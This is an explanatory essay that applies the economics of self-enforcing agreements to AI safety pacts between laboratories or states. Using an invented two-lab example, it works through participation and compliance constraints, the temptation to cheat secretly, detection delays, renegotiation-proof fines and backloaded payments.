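# Keeping AI safety agreements worth honouring as the parties' capabilities grow

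## Why can a safety agreement that suits everyone today fail later?

In an AI safety agreement, companies or states promise each other how they will develop and use artificial intelligence, including which systems they will not build, what tests a system must pass before release, and how fast they will move. The usual argument for such agreements is that one careful developer cannot manage AI's risks alone. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper, Mindermann, Galeev et al., 2026) argues that only coalitions of companies or countries can deal with many of the risks that AI poses to whole societies. A developer that slows down by itself also falls behind its rivals, which is why employees of the leading companies were petitioning Washington in July 2026 to back an international framework, as Axios reported in *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum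 grows for safety slowdown*.

*International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) reviewed the agreements that researchers had proposed since 2023. Most would set a threshold for the computing power ("compute") used to train a model and regulate any model that exceeds it. Some add incentives to sign, such as shared research or trade privileges. But a party decides whether to sign based on its prospects at the time. A few years later it may have far more chips, better models and a different view of what it could achieve alone, so the agreement can fail even if every party signed it sincerely.

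### What the parties would be agreeing on

The terms have to be precise enough for the parties to recognise a breach. The most demanding form of precision comes from guaranteed safe AI, a family of methods that *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) brought under one definition. Each system has a *world model*, which describes mathematically how the system's actions affect its surroundings, including any uncertainty. A *safety specification* states which effects are acceptable. A *verifier* then produces a certificate that outsiders can audit. Ideally the certificate proves that the system satisfies the specification relative to the world model, but it may offer a weaker guarantee, such as an upper limit on the probability that the system violates the specification. For a machine that synthesises DNA, the specification might require it to reject any sequence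 useful for making a pathogen, and the world model would then have to relate molecular structure to disease.

The parties cannot use a proof to decide which specification to write. Somebody has to decide how large a chance of harm is tolerable and what to give up for a smaller one, and Dalrymple and colleagues say that such criteria should ideally come from collective deliberation. Parties will deliberate with their own interests in mind. A company with few chips, for example, may like a cap on training compute more than a company with many. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* (2024), a call for proposals from the British agency that funds much of this work, asked researchers for bargaining methods that could handle "irreconcilable differences" in goals and in tolerance for risk. In May 2026 the problem was still on the programme's list of open challenges. In the programme's revised thesis, also titled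 *Safeguarded AI*, Ammann judged a timely international consensus on such checks less likely than before and turned the programme towards making society more resilient.

Certificates would still help rivals who do not trust each other, since each could check the other's system against a text they can all read. Dalrymple and colleagues compare this with nuclear treaties, several of which were ratified largely because states could verify one another's activities. But a certificate covers only the system someone has submitted for checking, and it gives the owner no reason to submit the next one.

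### Two laboratories, one of which grows

Suppose that two laboratories, Alder and Birch, are about equally strong. If they race, each runs a fair chance of losing everything in an accident. So they sign a specification that slows them both, and each expects a profit of 10 a year for as long as the arrangement lasts. (All the numbers here are invented.)

A company values a profit next year less than the same profit now, if only because it may not survive to collect it. The *discount factor* is the weight, between 0 and 1, that a party gives to a benefit one period later. If it is 0.9, a profit of 10 next year is worth 9 today, and the same profit a year later is worth 8.1. A profit of 10 every year forever, starting this year, is worth 100 today. This is each laboratory's *continuation value*, which is what it can expect from now on if everyone keeps to the agreement. Its *outside option*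 is what it can expect from now on if it leaves. At signing, the outside option is 70 for each laboratory, because leaving means the race that both wanted to avoid. Since 100 is more than 70, both sign and intend to keep the agreement.

Three years later Alder has a better training method and twice the chips. It could now take most of the market by itself, so its outside option has risen to 120. Birch's has dropped to 30, because Birch would be racing a much stronger rival. The agreement still gives each of them 10 a year, or 100 in total, so Alder leaves.

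It leaves by a rule that Telser (1980), in *A Theory of Self-Enforcing Agreements*, put in a single sentence: a party stops if and only if the gain from stopping exceeds the present value of what it expects from continuing. An agreement is *self-enforcing* if every party prefers to keep it at every date without an outside enforcer. The one between Alder and Birch was self-enforcing for three years and then it wasn't. (Economists call the requirement that staying must beat leaving at every date, and not merely at the signing, a dynamic participation constraint.)

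The two laboratories had 200 between them under the agreement and have 150 without it, so its collapse wasted 50. Birch could have kept Alder in by giving up 25. That would have left Alder with 125 and Birch with 75, and both would have done better than they do apart. The agreement was still worth having, but the shares fixed at the signing no longer matched what each party could get alone. If Alder's outside option had risen to 180 instead, the two would have had 210 apart and 200 together, and no division of the 200 could have kept both in the agreement.

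At the start, neither Alder nor Birch knew which of them would pull ahead, and both would probably have been glad to bind the eventual winner. They could not do so because of *limited commitment*, which means that either can break a promise when it benefits them. Buying Alder's loyalty runs into the same problem. If Birch hands over the 25 in one payment, Alder can take the money and leave with 145. If Birch pays in yearly instalments, Alder has to believe that Birch will keep paying. One party may also be better able to commit than the other. *The Time Structure of Self-Enforcing Agreements* (Ray, 2002) analyses a relationship in which one party can commit itself to the current agreement while the other is free to renege on it.

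Machiavelli recognised this problem centuries ago. *A theory of self-enforcing agreements* (Telser, 1987) opens with his advice that a prudent ruler should not keep faith against his interest "when the reasons which made him bind himself no longer exist".

### Signing, staying and complying

A party's decision to sign a safety agreement depends on its prospects that day, but its decision to stay depends on its prospects every day afterwards. Compliance is a separate question, because a party can remain in the agreement, collect its share, and secretly train a model that the specification forbids.

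Suppose Birch now pays Alder enough to make the agreement worth 125 to Alder. Alder stays, because leaving openly is worth only 120. But if Alder could train in secret for a year while Birch, suspecting nothing, kept holding back, the head start might make cheating worth 140. Alder would then do better to stay in the agreement and cheat. The *compliance constraint* requires complying to be worth at least as much as the best way of breaking the terms, including secret ways. It is therefore stricter than the requirement that a party should not want to leave.

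The economist Scott Barrett has studied this distinction in treaties, mostly environmental ones. In *International Cooperation and the International Commons*, he points out that no state has to sign a treaty, and that there may be no way to force a state that has signed to comply. He thinks getting states to participate is much harder than getting them to comply. In *A Theory of International Cooperation* (1998), he argues that the most harmful thing a signatory can do to the others is to behave as it would after withdrawing. A threat that deters withdrawal will therefore easily deter cheating too, and the enforcement of compliance "comes free of charge".

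That argument works for the case Barrett modelled, in which identical countries can see a defection and respond to it. It probably does not apply to AI, because a hidden training run can go unanswered for months. During that time, the cheating party benefits more from the others holding back than it would if they competed openly. Cheating can then benefit a party more than leaving the agreement, as it did for Alder.

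Scholars have long disagreed about whether compliance needs enforcing at all. The lawyers Abram and Antonia Chayes pointed out that states mostly keep their treaties, and credited a norm of doing so. The political scientists Downs, Rocke and Barsoom replied, in a passage that Barrett (2008) quotes, that states comply because they are "avoiding deep cooperation" by signing treaties that require little. An agreement between laboratories that required only what every member would have done anyway would also have a perfect compliance record. Even if the Chayeses are right about the norm, it covers only the terms that a state has accepted. No norm obliges a state to join, and a norm of keeping agreements does little to restrain a member that withdraws lawfully. For climate policy, Barrett concludes in *Climate treaties and the imperative of enforcement* that a new treaty has to enforce both participation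 and compliance, and that tighter emission limits alone would not make it more effective.

### Why there may be no one to enforce it

The International Court of Justice can press a government to honour a treaty, but as Barrett notes, no institution has the power to make states comply for the good of all.

Companies are sometimes better placed. Where cooperation between firms is legal, they can write it into a contract that the courts will enforce, so it need not be self-enforcing. Where it is illegal, Barrett adds, the firms may not even be able to negotiate openly. An agreement among competitors to improve their products more slowly is worryingly close to what competition law exists to prevent. Critics have also warned that government intervention to slow AI could mainly protect incumbents and their profits, an objection that Fudenberg and Koh (2026) note at the start of *Cooperating against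 Catastrophe*.

A lawful contract also needs terms that a judge can check. MacLeod and Malcomson (1989) studied employment under the assumption that a court can verify only whether money changed hands and whether a person works for the firm. Anything else the two sides have agreed survives only if both of them want it to. The same would be true of much of a safety agreement. A court could establish whether Birch had paid Alder, but it might not be able to tell whether Alder had tried hard to find the dangerous abilities of its newest model. Guaranteed-safe methods, if they mature, could allow a judge to check more of the terms.

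A national regulator could bind companies in its own country without their consent, but it can't bind developers abroad, and a domestic industry that fears foreign rivals will press its government to relax the rules. Without an enforcer, the parties themselves judge whether a breach has occurred, and in Telser's account the injured party's only recourse is to end the agreement.

### What growth does to the bargain

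The most direct effect of growth is to raise a party's outside option, as Alder's growth did in the story. In Fudenberg and Koh's model of two AI firms, each firm's profit rises with its own capability and falls with its rival's. AI growth may also speed itself up, since better models accelerate the research that produces their successors. In *Agreements Have a Clock*, Gan (2026) models two rival powers that agree to a pause, and assumes that the same amount of compute yields research ten times as fast at the end of the dangerous period as at its beginning. An outside option that grows like that can become better than terms that looked generous when the parties wrote them.

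A stronger party can use its ability to leave the agreement to bargain for better terms. If it asks for money, the other members pay, but if it asks for a laxer specification, everyone is less safe. It will have regular chances to ask, because safety agreements need updating. In the proposals that Scholefield and colleagues reviewed, compute limits need periodic revision because better algorithms get the same model out of less computing, and the suggested intervals range from a couple of months to a year. Specifications also become outdated, because a rule that uses a measurable stand-in for harm may work well enough only until a system is capable enough to satisfy the stand-in and do the harm anyway. The parties therefore have good technical reasons to reopen the text, and each time they do, they bargain with the strength they have then.

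Growth can also make parties more tempted to try a *breakout*, an attempt to gain a decisive lead by advancing while the others comply. The deterrent is the *response window*, the time the others have to respond before the breakout succeeds. Gan's main point is that this window can shrink while everyone obeys the rules. During a pause, the best permitted models stop improving but chips keep accumulating, so a secret programme would need less time each month to catch up with those models, even though the visible gap between the two sides stays the same. In his example, which is an illustration and not an estimate, the weaker side would need 12 months to catch a halted leader at the start of the pause and under six months two years later. Fudenberg and Koh find that secrecy also makes restraint harder to sustain among companies. When a firm's newest capabilities stay hidden until it deploys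 them, a longer delay allows a larger lead before the rival can react.

Parties also keep an agreement because they fear how the others would respond to a breach, which is the only penalty in a self-enforcing agreement. While the two laboratories were equal, Birch's return to racing would have hurt Alder badly, but it may hardly affect Alder once Alder is far ahead. Birch might not carry out the threat either, because racing is dangerous for Birch too, and Barrett insists that a threat deters only if those who must carry it out would want to when the time comes. In Gan's model, a government that discovers a secret advance restarts its own development when recovering its position is worth the added cost and risk. If the rival is too far ahead for the government to recover its position, restarting may not be worthwhile, and the rival can work this out beforehand.

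A stronger party may, however, have more to lose. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, a disaster permanently ends the profits of both firms, so a company with a great future business puts more at stake whenever it advances faster than safety research can support. Even so, growth does not make firms more careful in the model, at least when the two are level with each other. Each advance raises a firm's profit by a fixed percentage, so a bigger firm's gain from racing and its loss in a disaster grow in the same proportion, and its size does not affect its choice. The choice does depend on how dangerous it is to run ahead, how fast safety research moves and how patient the firm is. Fudenberg and Koh chose that profit function to keep the analysis simple. A company whose next model would add little to an already enormous business should be more cautious than their firms, but only if it believes that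 its own advance is part of the danger. A leader that trusts its own safety work and distrusts everyone else's may take its larger stake as a reason to stay in front.

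## What condition must hold at every later date?

Alder left the agreement because its share no longer matched what it could get alone. The parties can find out in advance whether that will happen by writing out the participation and compliance constraints for every future date.

Call the parties 1 and 2, and let *i* stand for either of them. Dates run in periods from the signing, which is date 0, and δ is the discount factor. If party *i* receives xᵢ(t) at date *t*, after any payments between the parties, its continuation value is

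Vᵢ(t) = xᵢ(t) + δxᵢ(t+1) + δ²xᵢ(t+2) + …

Let Oᵢ(t) be the party's outside option at date *t*. Let Dᵢ(t) be the most it can get from that date on by breaking the terms in any way, whether it walks out, trains a forbidden model in secret or refuses to make a payment it owes. The dynamic participation constraint is

Vᵢ(t) ≥ Oᵢ(t) for every party *i* and every date *t*,

and the compliance constraint is

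Vᵢ(t) ≥ Dᵢ(t) for every party *i* and every date *t*.

D is never smaller than O, since walking out is one way of breaking the terms. Thomas and Worrall (2010), in *Dynamic Relational Contracts with Credit Constraints*, calculate D for two business partners as the most one partner can get today while the other still cooperates, plus what it can expect once cooperation has broken down for good.

### An even split that fails

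In a new version of the Alder and Birch example, the agreement yields a total of 10 a period, which they split equally. The discount factor is 0.9, so each share of 5 a period is worth 50 at every date. Outside the agreement, each would get 3 a period until date 5. From then on, Alder would get 6 a period and Birch would get 2.

| Date | Value of each share | Alder's outside option | Birch's outside option |
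|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 | 47.7 | 24.1 |
| 2 | 50 | 51.9 | 22.7 |
| 5 | 50 | 60 | 20 |

At the signing, Alder's five lean periods outside the agreement would be worth 12.3 and all later periods 35.4, for a total of 47.7. Joining is worth 50, so Alder joins. At date 5, staying is still worth 50 but leaving is worth 60, so Alder leaves.

Alder's participation constraint already fails at date 2, when staying forever is worth 50 and leaving is worth 51.9. Alder still does better by waiting until date 5 to leave, because until then it gets 5 a period inside the agreement and would get only 3 outside. Birch might not mind a partner that leaves after five periods, since getting 5 in each of those periods is better than getting 3.

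But if the parties can gain anything by cheating, a failure that everyone expects at date 5 can stop the agreement from working at date 0. At date 4, both know that the agreement will end at date 5 whatever they do, so neither loses anything by cheating. At date 3, they can foresee this, so they have no future cooperation to protect then either. The same reasoning applies to each earlier date, back to the signing. This is why MacLeod and Malcomson find that the informal employment contracts they study can be self-enforcing only if they have no fixed last day.

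### Adding up the temptations

At date 5 the agreement is still worth 100 to the two laboratories together, and their outside options total only 80. Suppose that Birch pays Alder 2 at the end of every period from then on. Alder gets 7 a period, worth 70, and stays. Birch gets 3 a period, worth 30, which is better than the 20 it could get by leaving. If Birch instead kept its full 5 and let the agreement collapse, it would get 5 now and its outside option of 20 one period later. Together these are worth 23 in today's terms, which is still less than 30, so Birch pays.

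One can tell whether such a division exists without finding it. Let W(t) be the agreement's total value at date *t*. If both parties satisfy their compliance constraints, then adding the two constraints together shows that W(t) is at least D₁(t) + D₂(t). Conversely, if W(t) is at least that large at every date, the parties can give each of them its D and share out whatever remains as they like. The joint test is therefore

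D₁(t) + D₂(t) ≤ W(t) at every date *t*.

Some division of the benefits keeps everyone in the agreement if and only if the condition holds. In the example, the left side is 60 + 23 = 83 and the right side is 100. The condition is exact only if the parties can transfer benefits freely, value a unit of benefit equally and notice a breach before the next payment is due.

MacLeod and Malcomson prove a version of this result for a firm and a worker, in which the discounted value of staying together must at least equal the gains from cheating today. For Alder and Birch, the next period's surplus over the outside options is 20, which is worth 18 now, so the agreement can hold as long as their combined gains from one period of cheating do not exceed 18. The proof lets the outside payoffs follow any path over time, so it also covers a party that grows. It also implies that a fixed break-up fee would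 not help. If a court cannot tell who caused the break-up, the same party has to pay the fee whoever was at fault. The fee then reduces that party's gain from cheating and raises the other's by the same amount, so their combined gains do not change.

### When growth breaks the agreement

Suppose the worst either laboratory can do is return to racing. Then D₁ + D₂ is roughly what the two would earn in a race, apart from small sums such as the 3 that Birch could gain by withholding a payment. The agreement passes the test if it is worth clearly more than a race, no matter how uneven growth has made the race.

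A breakout is different. Suppose that Alder could use Birch's restraint to seize a decisive lead, and that this would be worth 85 to Alder. Since 85 + 20 is more than 100, no division works. To hold Alder, Birch would have to live on 15, and it would rather leave and get 20. Yet the agreement still beats a race by 100 to 80. The test fails because part of Alder's 85 would come out of Birch's pocket. The 85 and the 20 could never both come true, but each is what one party would give up by complying, so the agreement has to outbid both. (What rivals do in that position is the subject of a later section.)

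An agreement can also fail because the parties cannot transfer its benefits to each other. Much of a safety agreement's benefit is a lower chance of disaster, and Birch can't give its share of that to Alder. If only 0.5 of the 5 Birch gets each period is money, Birch can raise Alder's share to at most 5.5, so Alder leaves to get 6. Rivals have found ways to transfer commercial benefits, though. For example, members of the illegal citric acid and lysine cartels had to buy from their competitors if they had sold more than their quota in the previous period (Kranz, 2012, *Discounted Stochastic Games with Voluntary Transfers*).

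Thomas and Worrall study a harder case, in which two partners invest in a joint product, neither can borrow, and each one's investment increases what the other could take by leaving. When the first partner invests more, the second needs a larger share to stay, and there may be no division that both satisfies the second and repays the first. The partners then invest too little. Laboratories that pool research would face this problem whenever a laboratory that broke the agreement could still use the research.

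Birch's promise to pay has to stay credible too. If Birch expects a breakthrough of its own at date 9, Alder has to allow for that at date 5.

### Promised value

The test has to hold at every date, and what a party deserves at a given date could depend on everything that has happened since the signing. Even if only one thing could go right or wrong in each period, there would be 1,024 possible histories after ten periods. No one could realistically write a plan that specified what to do after each of them, let alone check it.

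Economists get round this by keeping a running account of what each party is owed. The method comes from Abreu, Pearce and Stacchetti's work of 1990, which Levin (2006), in *Repeated Games II*, explains to students. Every value that a party can expect from a self-enforcing agreement splits into what it gets today and the value that the agreement promises it from tomorrow on:

Vᵢ(t) = xᵢ(t) + δVᵢ(t+1).

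This *promised value* is all the parties need to remember about the past. If Alder is owed 70, it can receive 7 today and a promise of 70 again tomorrow, or 5 today and a promise of 72.2. The reason Alder is owed 70 makes no difference. For example, it may have grown stronger, or Birch may be making up for an old injury. Spear and Srivastava (1987), in *On Repeated Moral Hazard with Discounting*, used the same device for an employer and a worker, and showed that it turns a problem with many periods into a static one. At each date the parties choose only today's actions, today's payments and tomorrow's promises.

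Nobody enforces the promises from outside, so each one has to be a promise that the parties will want to keep when the time comes. Levin illustrates this with a game in which two players get 1 each per period if both cooperate and 0 each if both defect. A player who defects alone gets 2, and the other loses 1. Suppose the players use only two promises, "1 a period" and "0 a period". They keep the promise of 1 by cooperating today, then promising 1 again tomorrow if both cooperated and 0 if either defected. They keep the promise of 0 by defecting today and promising 0 again tomorrow. If the discount factor is at least 0.5, neither player gains by departing from either plan. Keeping these two promises requires no promises beyond the pair, and Abreu, Pearce and Stacchetti call such a set *self-generating*.

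As the parties' capabilities grow, they have to keep track of their present strength as well as what they owe each other. In his lecture notes *Dynamic Contracts*, Koeppl (2014) considers an insurer whose customers can walk away at any time. He warns that such a problem is generally very hard to solve if the value of walking away changes over time and the promises have no fixed bounds. Kranz's model allows for changing strength, since the "state" on which actions and payments depend can include each party's current outside option. He also shows that when players can pay each other, three numbers are enough to describe everything two parties could achieve from a given state, namely the highest joint value and the harshest credible punishment for each party. Alder and Birch's problem is even easier because nothing changes after date 5, so they can solve that date first and work backwards to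 the signing.

### How patience and detection enter

Cheating usually brings a gain now and a loss later, so patient parties are easier to hold to an agreement. Kranz gives an example with two unequal players. If both cooperate, player 1 gets 4 per period and player 2 gets 2. If player 1 cheats, it gets 5 once and then 0 forever, because cooperation ends. If player 2 cheats, it gets 6 once and then 1 forever. Player 1 will cooperate if its discount factor is at least 0.2, but player 2 needs 0.8, because it gets less from cooperating, gains more by cheating and loses less afterwards. If player 1 pays player 2 the equivalent of 1.5 per period, both need a discount factor of only 0.5, which is also what the joint test requires. Player 1 had more incentive to cooperate than it needed, and the payment transfers the excess to player 2.

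Patience can instead make a party that expects to grow less willing to sign. Alder accepted the even split on the first day partly because date 5 was a long way off. With a discount factor above about 0.92 instead of 0.9, Alder would give its future strength more weight, and the even split would fail its participation constraint at signing.

Slower detection makes cheating more profitable, because a party that cheats keeps collecting the gains until the others discover the breach. At date 5, Birch pays Alder 2 a period and compliance is worth 70 to Alder. Suppose that a forbidden training programme would earn Alder 10 a period, on top of Birch's payments, until Birch discovered it. After that, Alder would get its usual 6 a period. If the programme stays secret for one period, cheating is worth 12 + 54 = 66, so Alder complies. If it stays secret for two, cheating is worth 71.4, so Alder cheats.

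Birch can try to restore the lost security by paying more, but part of the money is wasted because a cheat also collects the higher payments until Birch finds out. Birch has to pay about 2.2 a period to deter cheating that stays hidden for two periods, and about 2.9 if it stays hidden for three. Birch will not pay 2.9, because above 2.7 it would do better to keep the money and let the agreement end. So in this example the agreement can survive a detection delay of two periods but not three. With a three-period delay, better monitoring would save the agreement where higher payments could not.

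So far Birch has eventually learned the truth, but real evidence may be ambiguous. For example, a laboratory's unexplained purchase of chips could have an innocent purpose. In another version of Levin's game, the players see only a sign, good or bad, that depends partly on chance. They cooperate if the last sign was good and defect if it was bad. Suppose the sign is good 90% of the time if both cooperate, 40% if one defects and 10% if both do. The players then need a discount factor of at least 0.77, compared with 0.5 when they could see everything. If the three figures are 80%, 45% and 20%, the required discount factor is above 1, so this arrangement fails however patient the players are.

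The parties may also punish each other when nobody has cheated, because the evidence is ambiguous. Levin describes Green and Porter's 1984 model of a cartel, in which firms see only the market price and start a price war whenever it falls too low. Every firm keeps to its quota, but weak demand still sets off price wars. The firms could tolerate lower prices before reacting, but that would make cheating more attractive. Rivals who monitor each other's laboratories with imperfect instruments would face the same trade-off, and a false alarm that sent them back to racing could do far more harm than a price war.

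### Punishments the parties would not want to cancel

All these calculations assume that the parties carry out the punishment. The simplest threat is that after any breach everyone returns to racing permanently. But suppose Alder cheats and Birch finds out. The two could race, for a joint value of 80, or overlook the breach and continue with an agreement worth 100. Alder will propose continuing, and Birch has good reason to accept. If Alder can foresee this, the threat won't deter it from cheating.

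Farrell and Maskin (1989), in *Renegotiation in Repeated Games*, made this objection to the standard theory, which checks only that no player would want to abandon a punishment alone. They also require that the players never all prefer another part of their plan to the part they have reached. A plan that meets this requirement is *weakly renegotiation-proof*. Bernheim and Ray (1989), in *Collective dynamic consistency in repeated games*, independently arrived at the same condition.

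The parties can satisfy this condition by punishing the cheat without hurting the victim. Farrell and Maskin prove that, for sufficiently patient players, a pair of payoffs is weakly renegotiation-proof if each player can be punished in a way that gives the other at least its normal payoff and leaves the punished player with less than its normal payoff, however it responds. In their example, two players get 2 each from cooperating, and one who defects alone gets 3 while the other loses 1. After a breach, the cheat has to cooperate for a while while the victim defects. The victim then gets 3 a period, so it has no reason to let the cheat off early. The cheat submits because mutual cooperation resumes afterwards.

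In this game the softer-looking punishment deters as well as permanent defection, and both work if the discount factor is at least one third. Farrell and Maskin point out that this is unusual. In many games, requiring punishments to survive renegotiation limits what the players can achieve, and it may rule out very unequal agreements. When two firms compete on price and can't pay each other, an agreement to share the full monopoly profit is weakly renegotiation-proof only if each gets almost a third of it. If one firm got less, the other would have to keep earning its large share during the punishment, which would require prices high enough for the punished firm to undercut.

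Payments relax this limit because a cheat can settle with a fine. Suppose Birch catches Alder within the period. If the agreement ended, Alder would go from 70 to 60 at the next date, a loss of 10, which is worth 9 now, so Alder will pay a fine of up to 9 to stay in. A fine of 9 hurts Alder as much as the end of the agreement would, but Birch receives the money and the two keep the agreement's full value, so neither has a reason to propose anything else. This is a strong argument for enforcing a safety agreement with fines, or with a period in which the offender has to hold back while the others catch up, rather than with a threat to resume the race.

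Some theorists think the worry about renegotiation is overstated. Farrell and Maskin discuss work by de Marzo from 1988 in which a social norm supports the original plan and any player can insist on returning to it at any time, which makes harsher punishments credible again. Rival AI developers probably lack a norm that strong, and cautious parties would do better not to count on one.

With more than two parties, a punishment also has to survive private deals between some of them. For this reason, Farrell and Maskin doubted that their own concept suited larger groups. *Renegotiation-Proof Multilateral Enforcement* (Ali, Miller and Yang, 2017) studies groups in which many partners punish a player who has cheated only one of them. It finds that if everyone can see what everyone does, requiring punishments to survive renegotiation leaves the group no worse off. That makes public evidence of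 a breach more valuable than evidence that only the injured party holds.

The fine relies on Farrell and Maskin's assumption that players face the same game in every period, whatever they did before, so a cheat that has served its punishment is back where it started. A safety agreement fits this assumption poorly, because Alder would keep what it learned from the forbidden training run. If that raised its outside option from 60 to 65, the largest fine it would accept would fall from 9 to 4.5, and the payments that satisfied it before the breach might no longer satisfy it. The parties would then have to punish Alder and raise its share at the same time, unless they could make it delete the model.

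## How should benefits be spread over time to hold a party that is growing?

When Alder outgrew its even share at date 5, Birch kept it in the agreement by giving it 2 a period from then on. Valued at signing, this makes the agreement worth about 62 to Alder and 38 to Birch, although the two are equally strong on that day. They can keep Alder in the agreement while Birch gives up less if Alder accepts less at the start in return for its later reward.

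### Paying less early and more later

Economists call this *backloading*, which means paying a party less early and more later, so that it has more to lose by leaving. With a discount factor of 0.9, Alder values a payment of 0.59 at date 0 and a payment of 1 at date 5 equally when it signs. Alder keeps the early payment even if it then leaves, but it would lose the late payment by leaving at date 1, 2, 3 or 4. The late payment also becomes worth more to Alder as date 5 approaches, so it discourages leaving more strongly over time.

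Suppose that Alder gets about 3.56 a period until date 5 and 6 a period afterwards, and that Birch gets the rest of the 10. Compared with an even split, Alder gives up 1.44 a period for the first five periods, a loss worth 5.9 at signing. The extra 1 a period it gets later is also worth 5.9 at signing, so each side's future benefits are still worth 50 at that date.

| Date | Staying, for Alder | Alder's outside option | Staying, for Birch | Birch's outside option |
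|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 | 47.7 | 50 | 24.1 |
| 2 | 53.4 | 51.9 | 46.6 | 22.7 |
| 4 | 57.6 | 57 | 42.4 | 21 |
| 5 | 60 | 60 | 40 | 20 |

Alder now has no reason to leave at any date, but from date 5 staying is only as good for it as leaving, and real parties would want a margin.

The table shows that the participation constraint holds, but the compliance constraint can still fail. If each laboratory collects 5 a period and Alder must then hand 1.44 of its share to Birch, Alder can refuse to pay and leave one period later. At date 4 that would be worth 59, against 57.6 for complying. Slightly more backloading solves the problem. If Alder gets 3.27 a period until date 5 and 6.2 afterwards, the package is still worth 50 at the signing, and complying at date 4 is worth 59.1. The parties could also ensure that Alder never holds the money, for instance by giving Birch a larger sales quota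 in the early years.

### Why terms drift towards the party that can leave

Ray asked what an efficient agreement looks like over time when one side can break its word more easily than the other. In his model, the principal, such as an employer or a lender, can refuse to deal at the start of a period but must honour that period's terms once it has accepted them. The agent can take what the principal provides and then renege. A sequence of agreements is efficient if no other self-enforcing sequence would make one side better off without making the other worse off.

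Ray proves that, after a finite number of dates, every efficient sequence reaches the terms that are best for the agent and keeps them from then on. Bargaining power affects only how long this takes. A strong principal takes most of the gains during a long early phase. If the agent has all the power, it gets the final terms immediately and there is no backloading.

In one of his examples, a lender advances working capital each period to a borrower, who could keep the proceeds instead of repaying. For most of the early phase, the borrower hands over everything it produces while the loans get larger. In the final phase, the loan stays the same size and the borrower repays only the loan and its interest, keeping all the profit. The prospect of that final phase stops the borrower from keeping the money earlier, and as it gets closer, the lender can safely lend more.

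Ray's proof is by contradiction. It starts with an efficient sequence in which the principal always expects some future profit. The principal could then pay the agent slightly less today and make up the difference later without wanting to quit. The agent would lose nothing overall but would have more to lose by reneging in the meantime. The two sides could therefore agree on something more ambitious today, such as a larger loan, and share the gain, so the original sequence could not have been efficient. The principal's expected future profit must therefore reach zero at some date, and from then on the agent gets everything that a self-enforcing agreement can give it.

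The argument is hardest for agents who value money differently at different dates. A poor agent may lose more from a pay cut today than it gains from being repaid later. Ray shows that the value of money to the agent, relative to its value to the principal, can't rise along an efficient sequence at the dates when the agent's pay can be cut, so it approaches a limit. Late enough in the sequence, the loss from postponing a small payment is negligible compared with the improvement in the agent's incentives.

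Growing capability violates several of the theorem's assumptions. In Ray's model, what the agent can get by reneging depends on the current terms but not on the date, so there is one set of final terms for the parties to settle on. Alder's outside option does depend on the date, so terms that keep Alder in the agreement at date 5 may not do so at date 10, and if the outside option grows enough, no terms will.

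Ray also assumes that an extra payment never helps the agent more if it reneges than if it complies. A laboratory that spends its payments on chips may violate this assumption, because the chips add to what it could do alone. Ray expects his results would generally fail without the assumption. Birch, unlike the principal in Ray's model, can also break the terms in the middle of a period.

Ray also assumes that the parties bargain only once, at the beginning. He points out that if they bargained again in every period with the same relative power, the terms could not shift towards the agent. This is awkward for safety agreements, which need regular technical revisions. After receiving the larger share until date 5, Birch could use a scheduled revision to ask for an even split again. If Alder saw this coming, it might refuse to make the early sacrifice. Keeping the payment schedule out of the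 technical revisions would help.

So the theorem does not apply to Alder and Birch, but the reason for postponing payments does, as long as Alder believes that the later payments will come. Ray also suggests that in larger groups the terms would shift over time in favour of the members who find it easiest not to comply. An agreement designed this way rewards the ability to leave, which gives every member some reason to increase that ability.

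### Changing the terms only when a party would otherwise leave

A party that cares only about the discounted total of its payments is no worse off when one is postponed, as long as that total stays the same. But most organisations prefer a steadier income, so they will want to postpone only as much as they need to.

*Self-Enforcing Wage Contracts* (Thomas and Worrall, 1988) models a firm and a worker who dislikes risk. Either can leave at any time and trade labour at the market wage, which varies at random. In the best contract, each market wage has a range of acceptable contract wages around it. The contract wage stays the same while it is inside the current range. If the market wage moves so far that the contract wage falls outside the new range, the contract wage changes by the smallest amount that brings it back in. A worker with good outside offers therefore gets a raise just large enough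 to keep her. She keeps the raise when the offers disappear, unless the market wage falls so far that the firm would rather leave.

Kocherlakota's *Efficient Bilateral Risk Sharing Without Commitment* (1993) considers two people who pool unstable incomes but cannot commit to keep doing so. If at least one perfectly efficient division is self-enforcing, every efficient arrangement eventually settles on such a division, and the lack of commitment makes no difference in the long run. If none is, the shares keep shifting as each person in turn becomes tempted to leave, as Koeppl explains in his lecture notes.

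*Pareto weights* can describe all these contracts. A Pareto weight is the importance that a joint plan gives to one party's interests relative to the others'. *Recursive Contracts* (Marcet and Marimon, 2019) developed the general method, and Koeppl derives a version for insurance.

Suppose the parties choose the plan that maximises a weighted sum of their values, subject to each party's participation constraint at every date. Let uᵢ(t) be the benefit that party *i* gets from its share at date *t*. Attach to each constraint a price μᵢ(t), which measures how much the parties would gain jointly if that constraint were slightly looser. The price is zero at any date when the party would stay anyway. Because a constraint covers everything the party gets from that date onwards, its price applies to all later benefits. For one party, the priced benefits add up to

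μ(0)[u(0) + δu(1) + δ²u(2) + …] + δμ(1)[u(1) + δu(2) + …] + …

and grouping them by date gives

μ(0)u(0) + δ[μ(0) + μ(1)]u(1) + δ²[μ(0) + μ(1) + μ(2)]u(2) + …

The benefit at each date thus carries the sum of all the prices up to that date. If λᵢ(t) is party *i*'s Pareto weight, the updating rule is

λᵢ(t) = λᵢ(t−1) + μᵢ(t),

starting from the weight that the party negotiated at the signing. At each date, the parties divide the benefits to maximise λ₁(t)u₁(t) + λ₂(t)u₂(t). Like the promised value in the previous section, the current weights hold everything the parties need to remember about the past.

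Suppose Alder and Birch value income logarithmically, so that a 10% increase is worth the same to a party whether it is rich or poor. They then divide the 10 in proportion to their weights. If they start with equal weights, each gets 5 until date 5. The split doesn't need to change earlier, because Alder knows its terms will improve. At date 5 Alder needs 6 a period to stay, so its weight rises to 1.5 times Birch's and the split becomes 6 and 4. It stays there because neither outside option changes again.

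Equal weights favour Alder overall. For the agreement to be worth the same to both parties at the signing, Alder has to start with about 0.56 times Birch's weight, which gives it 3.58 a period until date 5. This schedule is almost the same as before, but the uneven timing now leaves both parties worse off. At the signing, each values its prospects as much as a steady income of 4.86 a period, compared with 5 under an even split that both could keep.

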